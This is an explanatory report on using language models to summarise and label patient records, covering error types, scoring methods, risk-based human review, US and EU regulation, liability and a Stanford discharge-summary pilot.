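# Using AI to summarise and label health data, and the human review that high-stakes outputs need

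## Health-data work and how language models do it

Many people in health care spend their days condensing written records or extracting facts from them. Hospitals, disease registries, drug-safety teams, researchers and insurers now give part of this work to large language models, programs that generate text in response to text. Summarisation condenses records or a conversation into a shorter text that someone reads instead of the source, or before it. Annotation attaches a label or value to a text, such as "has diabetes: yes" or a date of surgery; when it follows a fixed list of questions about each patient, practitioners call it chart abstraction. Errors in either can affect a patient's treatment or a published finding, so organisations often add human review, in which a qualified person checks the output against its source and can change or reject it before anyone uses it.

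An invented patient illustrates both tasks. A 68-year-old woman arrives by ambulance with a heart attack. Cardiologists open the blocked artery with a stent, a small mesh tube. She then develops a fever and a cough, and goes home on day ten. The doctor who discharges her took over the ward the day before and needs a summary of her stay. Weeks later, the hospital's registry team opens the same chart to answer questions for CathPCI, the American College of Cardiology's registry of heart catheter procedures, which covers more than 1,600 US hospitals. In *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 232 of this registry's questions, which range from date of birth to a frailty score.

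### What the chart contains

An electronic health record holds more than doctors' notes. The US government's introduction, *Electronic Health Records*, lists billing data, vital signs, diagnoses, medications, allergies, X-ray images and test results among its contents, and hospital systems also store orders for drugs and tests. Much of this is in fixed fields, where a computer can look up a potassium level or a billing code directly. The team's reasoning, such as why it chose one drug over another or what it suspected and later ruled out, is mostly in free text.

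Fixed fields alone leave a lot out. *Design and implementation of a natural language processing system* cites an audit, done at University College London Hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic, that found only 62% of inpatients' diagnoses on their problem lists. In *Using Structured Codes and Free-Text Notes to Measure Information Complementarity*, Seinen, Kors and colleagues (2025) compared codes with notes for 1.8 million Dutch primary-care patients. Only 13% of the medical concepts that their software found in the notes had a similar coded entry. That figure includes minor observations that no one would bother to code. For conditions alone it was 36%, so most conditions found in the notes still had no similar code.

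Copied text makes clinical notes hard to use. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, searched 104 million notes written between 2015 and 2020 in one US health system for runs of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. They found that 50.1% of all words were repeats. The software requires a new note for every visit or hospital day, so clinicians sensibly copy forward whatever still holds. But "on heparin", true on day three, can then reappear in the day-six note after the team has stopped the drug, with nothing to show that the entry is old. Steinkamp and colleagues also warn that copies of a mistake can multiply until no one can correct them all.

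Notes and tables often disagree as well. In *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators compared 105 notes from MIMIC-III, a public collection of older intensive-care records, with the measurements, prescriptions and diagnoses stored in tables for the same stays. The tables did not support 27% of the items in the notes (2,195 of 8,042), and the share was 42% for discharge summaries. These figures include both contradictions and statements with no matching entry, because the annotators used one label for both.

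### How a model does each task

The first step is to choose the documents, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. This limit is called the context window, and developers count it in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. According to *Toward Complete Hospital Discharge Summarization with Abstract Meaning Representation* (2026), records from the longest admissions exceed even the 2-million-token window of Gemini 2.0, an earlier Google model. Many inputs are far smaller. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compiled about 3,900 words per patient, which their system had to condense into something like the surgeons' own summaries of about 310 words.

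Developers usually filter the data even when all of it would fit in the model's input. Gao and colleagues' system sorts events by date around the operation and keeps only those where a drug starts or stops, or a result becomes abnormal or returns to normal. This removes pages of repetition, but it could also remove a blood count that falls for a week while staying in the normal range, and later steps can't recover it.

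For the registry, the choice of documents depends on the question. In a pilot on three patients, Matheson and colleagues had the model list every source in the chart that might answer each question. Questions about history and risk factors had 89 candidate sources on average, and the model could answer from fewer than half of them. Experienced abstractors then chose a fixed set of documents for each group of questions. The model received laboratory results for questions about potassium, only the discharge summary for where the patient went afterwards, and the whole chart for the time of arrival. If the discharge summary records that a patient went home, but a nurse's later note records a transfer to a rehabilitation clinic, the model doesn't receive the note and gives a wrong answer that matches its source.

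Some systems search the chart for relevant passages instead. A passage retrieved without its heading can be misleading. For example, "Stroke at 60" under "Family history" describes a relative, but could be mistaken for a fact about the patient if the heading is lost. Stinard (2026) built a search that keeps such qualifiers attached to each fact and tested it on *ClinicalBench*, a set of 400 questions about 43 patients. Keeping the qualifiers did not improve overall accuracy by itself. Accuracy improved when the system also matched its search to the type of question, for instance by looking for resolved conditions when the question concerned the past.

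The documents then go to the model with a prompt, the written instructions for the task. Matheson and colleagues' prompt contained an instruction to act as a clinical abstractor, the registry's definition of the question word for word, and the required output format. The exact definition matters because registry terms are narrower than everyday ones. A patient who reports "a small heart attack years ago" may or may not meet the criteria for a previous heart attack, and with a loosely worded prompt the model has to classify the case without those exact criteria.

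A summarising prompt has to specify what counts as important. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) tried 18 set-ups with GPT-4, since replaced, on transcripts of primary-care consultations. One of the better prompts told the model to include important negative findings, preserve quantities, and list a problem's status as unknown where the transcript did not give it. Adding a step that first broke the transcript into separate facts led to more fabrications and more omissions.

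The answer format can also introduce errors. Registry questions often require the model to choose from a list of permitted answers. If the chart has "possible pneumonia" and the list offers only yes and no, either answer changes the meaning. Headings in a summary can cause a similar problem, since a section called "Follow-up" may lead the model to write something even when nobody has arranged any follow-up.

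Prompts can therefore give a model the option to decline. Asgari and colleagues told the model to write "not mentioned" where the transcript had nothing. Matheson and colleagues instructed their models to answer when confident and decline when not. The models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for complex questions and Claude Haiku 3.5 for simple ones, declined only 43 times out of 4,214, and seldom even on the questions they most often got wrong. (The company that ran the study employs two of its four authors and the other two advise it, though this result is unfavourable to its product.) The database also needs a rule for handling "not mentioned". If it converts that entry to "no", missing information is recorded as a negative finding.

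The final step is the output, which is a single value for the registry and a page of prose for the doctor. The model may write that page in one pass or in stages. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches using models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Their staged system writes a first draft from the admission note and the final progress note. It then goes through the remaining progress notes in date order, adding what matters and tagging each new statement with its source note. A final pass checks for unsupported claims and turns the tags into links. The staged system captured more of the key facts with every model they tried, but it cost more to run.

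Most such summaries are abstractive: the model writes new sentences. An extractive system copies sentences from the source, as Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues explain in *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*. Copying avoids invented wording, but a copied sentence can still be out of date.

### How outputs go wrong

The examples below are invented and use the same patient.

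| Error | Meaning | In the chart | In the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | A statement that the source does not support; many papers call it hallucination | Nothing about follow-up | "Cardiology clinic in two weeks" |
| Omission | A fact that the output should contain and does not | "Rash after penicillin, day 3" | No mention of the reaction |
| Wrong negation | An absent finding becomes present, or the reverse | "No bleeding at puncture site" | Bleeding: yes |
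| Wrong person | A relative's illness becomes the patient's | "Brother had a stroke at 60" | Previous stroke: yes |
| Wrong time | A past or planned event becomes current, or events change order | "Heparin stopped on day 4" | "Continues on heparin" |
| Changed severity or certainty | A finding becomes graver, milder, firmer or more doubtful | "Possible pneumonia" | "Pneumonia" |

Several of these problems are older than language models. *ContextD* describes ConText, a rule-based program that looks for trigger phrases such as "no signs of" near a medical term. If it finds none, it treats the condition as real, recent and the patient's own, so every missed phrase produces a predictable kind of false positive. Newer labelling schemes make finer distinctions. The one in *Beyond Negation Detection* (2025) has separate labels for conditions that are present, absent, possible, hypothetical or someone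 else's.

Charts often record uncertain findings, so it matters when a summary changes how certain they sound. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) screened 800 MIMIC-III admissions for hedged findings and found at least three in 620 of them. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer* gives real examples of changed certainty from calls about heart-attack patients. Several times, a doctor described a drug as being considered or ready to give, and the model's summary listed it as given. Two of 31 summaries also had events in the wrong order.

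The same study shows that it can be hard to tell fabrication from reasonable inference. From a patient's confusion and history of cirrhosis, the model inferred hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance caused by liver failure, though no one on the call had named it. A doctor might well have drawn the same conclusion, but a reader of the summary would assume a colleague had diagnosed it.

An error's type does not determine its severity. Asgari and colleagues call an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when left uncorrected, and minor otherwise. The mix of error types also varies between settings. Asgari and colleagues count wrong negations as fabrications, and these made up 30% of the 191 fabrications in their study. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, which used the same categories at a Japanese hospital,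 reported none among 19. Nineteen is a small number, but a team would be unwise to assume that its mix of errors will match another hospital's.

### How to score an output

Counting errors requires a reference standard, which is the set of answers that scorers treat as correct. In the registry study, two certified abstractors independently answered every question before seeing any model output. They agreed on about 98% of answers and settled the rest by discussion. Shortcuts in creating reference answers are risky. Stinard generated them largely by software, then audited 120 questions and judged 56% of their reference answers defective. Across the full set, eight items attributed a relative's disease to the patient.

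A summary has no single correct version. Many studies compare a model's summary with one a doctor wrote, but Gao and colleagues cite evidence that up to 39% of the content of discharge summaries comes from outside documents or the clinician's own inference, so a model can lose marks for omitting information it never received. Grolleau and colleagues instead asked senior physicians to name three facts per patient that any good summary must contain.

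Raw agreement between raters can mislead when one answer is very common. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance two raters achieved, with 1 for complete agreement and 0 for no better than chance. In the registry study, a second reviewer sorted a sample of the questions into six categories and matched the first sorting 92% of the time, which gave a kappa of 0.89. If the raters were instead giving a yes/no label and each said "no" for 95% of patients, they would agree about 90.5% of the time by chance, so the same 92% would give a kappa of only 0.16. Doctors also disagree about summaries. When Grolleau and colleagues asked seven physicians whether each key fact was present, a single physician's kappa against the majority of the others averaged 0.67.

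Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the labeller finds, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unlabelled. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have diabetes, and a model labels 90 of them as diabetic along with 45 of the other 900. Its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity 95%, but one in three of its positive labels (45 of 135) is wrong, because non-cases far outnumber cases. At the same sensitivity and specificity, the share of positive labels that are wrong is higher for rarer conditions.

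### From output to decision

The discharging doctor is unlikely to have time to check the woman's summary against the whole chart. By Steinkamp and colleagues' figures, a doctor who sees ten patients with records of median length would have about 85 single-spaced pages to read. People also tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, a habit known as automation bias, so the doctor is likely to read the summary instead of the chart. If the summary leaves out the penicillin reaction, the family doctor who receives it has no reason to look for one and may well copy the summary's wording into the next note, which another model may later take as input.

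*Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* recommends that summaries identify their source documents and dates, separate documented facts from generated interpretation, and keep the original record accessible. Grolleau and colleagues' links partly meet these recommendations. They help readers check the statements in a summary but not find what it leaves out.

People who use a label often cannot see the text it came from. Once the registry team submits "previous stroke: yes", the answer joins those of thousands of other patients, and hospitals and researchers use the pooled data for quality reports and studies. They see the values but not the sentence about the brother, which stays in the hospital's chart. Standard data formats can remove more context. OMOP, a common format for research databases, leaves negated conditions out of its main condition table, as Stinard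 points out, so an analyst who looks only there cannot tell a patient whose doctors ruled out pneumonia from one whose doctors never considered it. A team can store the supporting passage and its date beside each label. Otherwise, an analyst who doubts a value has to ask the hospital to reopen the chart, and in a de-identified dataset it may be impossible to find out whose chart it was.

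## Deciding which outputs a person must check

A hospital that has clinicians compare every AI output with its source may lose most of the time it hoped to save, but if nobody checks anything, a wrong drug list will eventually reach a patient. The team that sets up a system therefore has to decide, for each task and before launch, which outputs a qualified person must check. The team can't decide this from the error rate alone, because a 2% error rate may be a nuisance in one task and dangerous in another.

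### Four questions about each task

The team should first write down what the output is, who receives it and what that person will do with it. The description should be as specific as "discharge summaries sent to family doctors", because "summaries" is too broad a category to sort.

1. What happens if the output is wrong? The answer should describe the worst error that could plausibly occur, and cover omissions as well as false statements.
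2. Would someone downstream notice in time? To notice, a person has to see the source or already know the facts, and also needs some reason to look.
3. Can anyone undo the harm? A registry can correct a field next month, but nobody can take back a dose of penicillin.
4. How many people would one repeated error reach? Language models tend to repeat their mistakes. One that overlooks "Family history" headings will probably do so in every chart with the same layout.

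Occasional spot checks are enough if no plausible error could change anyone's care, coverage or safety, or a finding that other people will rely on. A person should check every output before anyone uses it if an error could change any of these, is unlikely to be caught in time, and would cause harm that is hard to undo. Most other tasks suit sampling, in which reviewers check a random sample of outputs before launch and at intervals afterwards. The system also sends reviewers the outputs most likely to be wrong or harmful, which is called routing.

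If an AI tool is used widely, that is a reason to review a random sample of its outputs even when someone already checks each one. Reviewers who each see one wrong chart a month may never realise that the mistakes have the same cause. If a fault affects 2% of charts, a random sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one example.

For some tasks, a person must check every output but doesn't have time to do so. The organisation then has to change the task or do it without the language model.

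When team members disagree about an answer, they should use the more cautious one. They should also ask the recipients what they would notice, since a family doctor knows better than the hospital does which records the practice can open.

### Eight tasks sorted

The answers below are judgements about a typical setting, and a team should replace them with its own.

| Task and use | Plausible serious error | Would someone notice in time? | Can anyone undo the harm? | Reach of a repeated error | Check |
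|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking search results that a researcher will read in full | A key paper comes late in the pile | Yes | Yes | One literature review | Spot checks |
| Chart summary for a doctor who has the chart open | An allergy is missing | Usually, if the doctor consults the chart before acting | Not always | Every patient on the ward | Sample, mainly for omissions |
| Discharge summary sent to another clinic | A stopped drug appears as current | Rarely, as the clinic lacks the chart | Not always | Every discharged patient | Every summary |
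| Registry field | A relative's stroke becomes the patient's | Rarely | Yes, until someone acts on the data | Every chart with similar wording | Sample for each field, plus routing |
| Trial-eligibility label | A suitable patient is "ineligible" | No | Yes, while the trial is recruiting | Every candidate | Every "eligible", a sample of "ineligible" |
| Adverse-event report to a drug-safety team | A serious reaction becomes a minor one | Rarely | Not for patients harmed in the meantime | Everyone who takes the drug | Every report |
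| Insurance denial on medical grounds | A patient goes without necessary treatment | The patient may appeal, perhaps too late | Not always | Every member with a similar request | Every denial, by a licensed clinician |
| Priority label in an emergency department | A patient with a heart attack waits | Perhaps | No | Everyone in the queue | No time for one, so no general-purpose model |

The chart-summary row applies only if doctors also use the chart. Record systems usually log which documents each clinician opens, so a team can check whether they do. If doctors mostly read the summary alone, they are no better able to notice an omission than an outside clinic would be, so someone should check every summary.

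When AI labels patients as eligible or ineligible for a trial, the two labels need different checks. Research staff examine every "eligible" patient before enrolment anyway, so they will find most of the patients wrongly labelled eligible. Nobody looks again at the "ineligible" patients, but if the team checks a sample of them early enough, it can correct the prompt and run it again before the trial is full.

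Errors are also easier to detect in some registry fields than in others. A wrong date of birth will probably conflict with another table in the hospital's system, but there may be nothing there to contradict a wrong "previous stroke: yes". For a registry as long as CathPCI, it makes sense to group the questions and set a level of checking for each group, rather than one level for the whole form.

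### The same output in another use

The same label can need different levels of checking depending on how it is used. Suppose a model reads the note about the 68-year-old woman's brother and wrongly labels her "previous stroke: yes". If her own doctor sees this while talking to her, the doctor can correct it by asking one question. In the registry, the label enters a pooled dataset that nobody compares with her chart. In a screening tool for a trial that excludes stroke patients, the label rules her out, and she never hears about the trial.

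The role of a search ranking changes in the same way if the researcher decides to read only the top 200 results, because the model is then excluding papers and no reader will notice that they are missing.

Regulators also classify software by its use. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), from the US drug and medical device regulator, the FDA, describes a program that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against this program. If the program instead predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA treats it as a device and intends to oversee it.

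The use of an output often changes without anyone deciding that it should. For example, a doctor pastes a summary meant for the ward into a referral letter, or a researcher finds three years of stored labels at the hospital and builds a study on them. A team can guard against this by storing the intended use with each output and answering the four questions again before anyone uses the output for something else.

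### The FDA's test of independent review

In 2016 the US Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA explains how it interprets that exemption in non-binding guidance, which developers use to judge whether the agency will regulate their product. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one issued on 6 January. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the 6 January version had replaced the 2022 guidance.

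Software must meet all four conditions to qualify for the exemption. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information such as notes and individual test results. It must support a health professional's decisions without replacing or directing their judgement. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them.

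A program that summarises notes can often meet the first three conditions, and the FDA lists patient summaries such as discharge papers among its examples of decision support. The condition about independent review is harder to meet. The agency recommends that developers identify the intended users and patients, list the information the software needs, and describe in plain language how it works and how it performed in validation. The output should also alert the user to missing or unexpected data. For a language model's summary, this would mean at least showing which notes the model received and which it did not.

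One of the FDA's examples fails the test although it involves nothing urgent. The software reads a patient's record, including the latest mammography report, and lists options for follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites. But the doctor cannot tell which parts of the record it used or which factors most influenced its suggestions. The doctor also has too little detail about the training and validation data to judge whether the results apply to other patients. The FDA therefore classes the software as a device. A summary that ends with "consider stopping anticoagulation" but doesn't link to the notes behind that advice would have a similar weakness.

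Software for urgent decisions fails the test, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. The FDA notes that automation bias also increases when people must act quickly. Software can be a device even if it works only from text. One of the FDA's examples uses a radiologist's written findings and information from admission to indicate whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major stroke centre. Software that gives recommendations to patients or their families instead of professionals is also a device under this interpretation, though the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules against some low-risk products. A hospital that adapts a doctor's discharge tool for patients should therefore check the tool's legal status again.

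Exemption from device regulation does not reduce the need for human review. The condition for exemption concerns what the developer intends the software to make possible, and the FDA does not monitor whether doctors open the sources. A program that drafts discharge summaries could be exempt even though every summary it produces needs checking. The guidance also helps little with registry fields or literature searches, because it deals with advice to clinicians about patients.

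### The EU AI Act and the GDPR

Article 14 of the EU AI Act (European Commission, text as of 27 July 2026) requires human oversight only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers, meaning the developers or companies that put a system on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias. The article requires two people to confirm a result separately only for certain biometric identification systems.

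Article 14 does not yet apply to any of these systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date stays exempt until its design changes significantly. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes, which may matter to public hospitals. Suppliers often replace their language models, and each time they will have to consider whether the change is significant enough to end the exemption.

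A medical device counts as high-risk under the AI Act only if device law requires an outside body to assess it. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, points out that this excludes simple Class I devices, which manufacturers certify themselves. The Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product law gives equivalent protection. In those cases it can limit duties under the Act, including those in Article 14.

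In Annex III, the European Union lists risk assessment and pricing in health insurance, triage systems for emergency patients, and decisions on eligibility for public healthcare benefits. It does not list registry abstraction, literature sorting or ordinary discharge summaries.

The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of an AI system that summarises medical reports for an official, who uses the summaries to grant or deny healthcare benefits. The Commission places this system within Annex III but exempts it, because it only summarises and the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. The Commission also exempts summaries of interviews with applicants where the official was present and can check the text.

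Under this reasoning, the system is exempt from the high-risk requirements because a person is supposed to check its output, but those requirements include the measures meant to help people check well. If officials read only the summary, applicants have neither a proper human check nor the protection of the requirements. An organisation that relies on this exemption should keep evidence that its staff open the reports. It should also watch for changes to the examples, which are the Commission's interpretation and not law. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), which deal with the same classification, went out for comment in May.

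Article 4, as the European Union amended it in July 2026, already requires organisations to take measures to support AI literacy among staff who use AI systems of any risk level. Organisations do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of literacy.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Safeguards must also be in place. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, these include the person's right to have a human intervene and to contest the outcome. If the decision uses health data, the organisation needs either explicit consent or a legal basis that serves a substantial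 public interest.

Article 22 still applies to a decision if the human review is only a token step. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the result. The EU's Court of Justice went further in its December 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An AI-generated assessment of a patient's claim might count in the same way if the insurer's staff almost always follow it. The AI Act does not displace these rights. The Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 in November 2025, so organisations should check the text in force before relying on this outline.

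### AI scribes in England

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note. In *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in August that 27 different scribes were in use in England's health service. The patient watchdog Healthwatch England had already warned about errors. The UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), had not classified scribes as medical devices, so they did not need to pass its tests of safety and effectiveness before use.

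NHS England had taken a stricter view in guidance from April 2025. It said a plain transcript that qualified staff can easily verify was unlikely to count as a medical device, but a product that uses generative AI to summarise the conversation probably did and needed at least Class I status. UK manufacturers generally self-declare that a Class I device meets the rules, so a buyer would learn little about accuracy from that status. The MHRA published guidance in August 2026, and buyers should check a product against it.

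The answers to the four questions support checking every note, whatever the legal class. The doctor can spot a false statement because they were in the room, unlike the next clinician to read the record. The check also has to happen soon, while the doctor still remembers what the patient said.

### Insurance denials

Health insurers refuse some requests for treatment as medically unnecessary. *California SB 1120* (2024) prohibits AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on those grounds. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may do so, and they must consider the treating clinician's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. The law took effect on 1 January 2025, according to Law360's *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers*. Arizona, Maryland and Texas passed laws with similar aims in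 2025.

Insurers in California can still use AI in the process, but the tool must take account of the individual patient's clinical information and may not base its determination solely on group data. State regulators can inspect the tool, and the insurer must periodically review its performance. The prohibition covers denial, delay and modification but does not mention approval. One reason to treat approvals differently is that a wrong one mostly costs money. But California also reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for a clinician, so an insurer would need legal advice before automating approvals.

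Summaries are a less obvious risk. Suppose a model condenses 400 pages of records to one page for the insurer's doctor and leaves out the two cheaper drugs that the patient has already tried without success. The doctor refuses the expensive drug because the summary does not show that the patient tried the alternatives. A licensed person has made the decision, as the law requires, but has relied on an incomplete summary. The statute requires the doctor to consider the patient's history but does not specify whether a machine's summary is enough. It is safer for the doctor to open the original records before every denial and look specifically for evidence that supports the request.

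Deadlines make this harder. The insurer generally has five business days to decide after it receives the necessary information, and at most 72 hours if the patient faces an imminent and serious threat to health. If it cannot decide in time because it needs more information or an expert's opinion, the law allows it to notify the patient and the treating clinician and explain what is missing, so a reviewer who doubts a summary does not have to guess.

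In *Essential Services*, the European Commission places claims management in health insurance outside the high-risk category for insurance pricing, though it acknowledges that the outcome of a claim might affect what the patient gets from the policy. A patient whose private insurer automatically refuses a claim would have to rely on other law, including Article 22 of the GDPR.

### Who answers for a signed output

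Liability for a harmful output depends on the country and the facts. In general, a clinician who signs a note adopts its contents, whoever or whatever drafted it. A court or professional body will ask whether a reasonably careful clinician would have signed. An employer is usually liable for its staff's negligence and can also be at fault itself, for instance if it gave them no time to check. The developer may be liable for a defective product, although its contract with the hospital may shift some of the cost to the hospital. In its April 2025 guidance on scribes, NHS England warned that there was little case law and that NHS organisations might still be liable.

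In the EU, a revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient may then be able to claim against the developer without proving negligence, but will still have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm.

Often no individual signs registry fields or research labels. The hospital or research team is accountable for them, so it should name a person who is responsible for each dataset and can order corrections.

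Critics object that a signature shifts liability to the clinician without making the output safer. They say the hospital saves time and the developer makes a sale, while the doctor who approved the output takes the blame for an error that was hard to see. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) calls the clinician "the final filter" and cautions that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers. It also notes that organisations introduce these tools to reduce clinicians' workload, but clinicians who want that benefit may check less carefully.

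The objection is correct about a signature given without a real check, and evidence on what reviewers catch further supports it. But the rules described here generally require more than a signature. California's insurance reviewers must consider the patient's history, the FDA's exemption depends on access to the basis for a recommendation, and the GDPR requires a person who can change the result. A signer who has the source material, enough time to check the draft and the authority to reject it can stop an error before it reaches the patient. Removing the signature requirement would not provide any of those things.

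Personal responsibility for a note also gives a doctor a reason to refuse a bad one and complain about the tool. When a California insurer refuses a request, its notice to the treating clinician must include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. The clinician can then argue the case with someone who can reverse the decision.

The organisation has to make a proper check possible. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A developer can warn users about automation bias, but the hospital decides how many summaries each doctor must review in an hour. If the schedule leaves thirty seconds for each summary, the hospital should count those summaries as unchecked, even if a doctor has signed them, and should accept its share of the liability if one causes harm.

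## Summarising patient records

A summary of a hospital stay has to let someone who was not there take over the patient's care. The family doctor of the woman with the heart attack needs to know what the cardiologists did, which drugs she now takes and why, what went wrong, and what still needs to be done. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* points out that although a whole team gives the care, one clinician often has to assemble the summary from admission notes, ward-round entries, operation notes and test results.

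A good summary is hard to define. Researchers at NYU Langone, a New York hospital group, searched for an agreed definition of a good hospital course, the narrative part of a discharge summary, and found none, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) sets out the definition they wrote themselves, which requires a hospital course to be complete, concise, cohesive and free of fabrications. The first two requirements conflict, because a shorter text has to leave more out. What it can safely leave out depends on the reader, since an emergency doctor and a family doctor need different things from the same chart.

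### Choices in building a summariser

Many tools for summarising patient records work mainly from notes. MedAgentBrief, the staged system that Grolleau and colleagues built at Stanford, receives only notes that physicians have signed. A tool at the university hospital in Groningen also receives the problem list and coded events, but it gets laboratory and imaging results only where a note mentions them. If a biopsy result arrives and nobody writes about it, neither tool can include it. A draft produced at midnight also cannot cover a drug change made on the morning of discharge.

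AI tools can summarise a hospital stay in one pass or in several stages. NYU Langone's tool summarised each note, merged these summaries into one for each day, described how each day differed from the one before, and then wrote the final narrative from those descriptions. The developers needed this workaround because the models of 2023 could not process the notes from a whole stay at once. Small and colleagues report that the tool frequently put events in the wrong order. MedAgentBrief also works in stages, but it returns to the original notes each time. Using GPT-4o, Grolleau and colleagues found that its summaries included 65% of key facts, compared with 48% for a single prompt. Some errors remained. One summary presented a switch between two blood thinners, fondaparinux and apixaban, as a new prescription, which hid the patient's earlier treatment. Newer models can read most stays in one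 pass, so a team should test whether the extra stages are still worthwhile.

Stanford's fixed template has a one-line description of the patient, a short narrative and a section for each medical problem. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* goes further, with a list of questions about heart failure that the model answers from the record. In the pilot, physicians with these summaries often reviewed charts faster without losing accuracy. A blank answer also shows the reader that something is missing, which free prose does not. But this approach only covers diseases for which someone has written the questions.

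**Links to the source.** After its study, NYU Langone linked every fact in a draft to the note it came from. In *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, Subramanian and Rosner (2025) consider this a key feature for busy clinicians.

### The Stanford pilot

Stanford Health Care tried MedAgentBrief, a system running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in routine care from 1 August to 11 October 2025. The results appeared in *JAMA Network Open* in May 2026. The pilot took place on a 24-bed general medicine unit with 11 hospitalists (doctors who specialise in inpatient care). Every night the system drafted a hospital course for each patient and emailed it to the responsible doctor, who could use, edit or ignore it. It produced 1,274 drafts. The unit discharged 384 patients, and doctors used AI text in the final summaries of 219 (57%).

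The doctors gave feedback on 100 drafts and reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and fabrications in two. The researchers counted only invented content as fabrication, and recorded facts that the model got wrong separately. If fabrication included every unsupported statement, many of the 20 inaccurate drafts would also count as fabrications.

According to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), the omissions arose from events after the overnight draft, laboratory and pathology data stored outside the notes, and details that the model did not recognise as important. The researchers, quoted in TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, said that some drafts lacked discharge plans for stable chronic conditions, while others did not fully convey doubt about a diagnosis or gave an important detail too little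 emphasis.

Doctors also rated the harm that each draft could have caused if nobody had edited it. The conference abstract *MedAgentBrief* reports no potential for harm in 88 drafts, potential for mild harm in 11 (nine of them unlikely to cause it) and potential for moderate harm in one. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* describes the moderate-harm case. The draft correctly reported that the patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but left out that the nine-day course of treatment was already complete and that the oral drug was meant to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. Independent reviewers later decided that the draft posed no risk. No doctor reported potential for severe harm, but even a random sample of 100 with no such cases would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

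The sample was not random. The doctors had used 88 of the 100 drafts. They gave feedback on 40% of the drafts they used at discharge and only 7% of those they did not. If the doctors rejected some drafts for being poor, the true error rates are higher. The patients were also less severely ill than those on many wards. The researchers did not count errors in summaries that doctors wrote without the tool.

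The doctors' average burnout score fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, below the usual cutoff of 1.33. Ten doctors completed the survey both before and after the pilot, and two of them scored higher afterwards. The pilot had no control group, so the fall could have had other causes, such as a quieter season.

Time savings were small. Of the seven doctors with earlier time logs, five became faster, by up to 2.9 minutes per summary, and two became slower, by up to 1.5 minutes. Even the largest saving, from 10.7 to 7.8 minutes, was not statistically significant. About two-thirds of the doctors still felt that the tool saved time. The researchers concluded that its main benefit was to reduce mental effort, but their measure of mental workload supports this only weakly. The overall score fell from 57.5 to 52.3 out of 100, which could easily be chance, and three of the ten doctors' scores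 rose.

Stanford kept using the tool after the pilot but switched it off in April 2026, before the hospital's record-system supplier introduced a similar product. The pilot's results may not apply to that replacement.

### How drafts compare with doctors' own summaries

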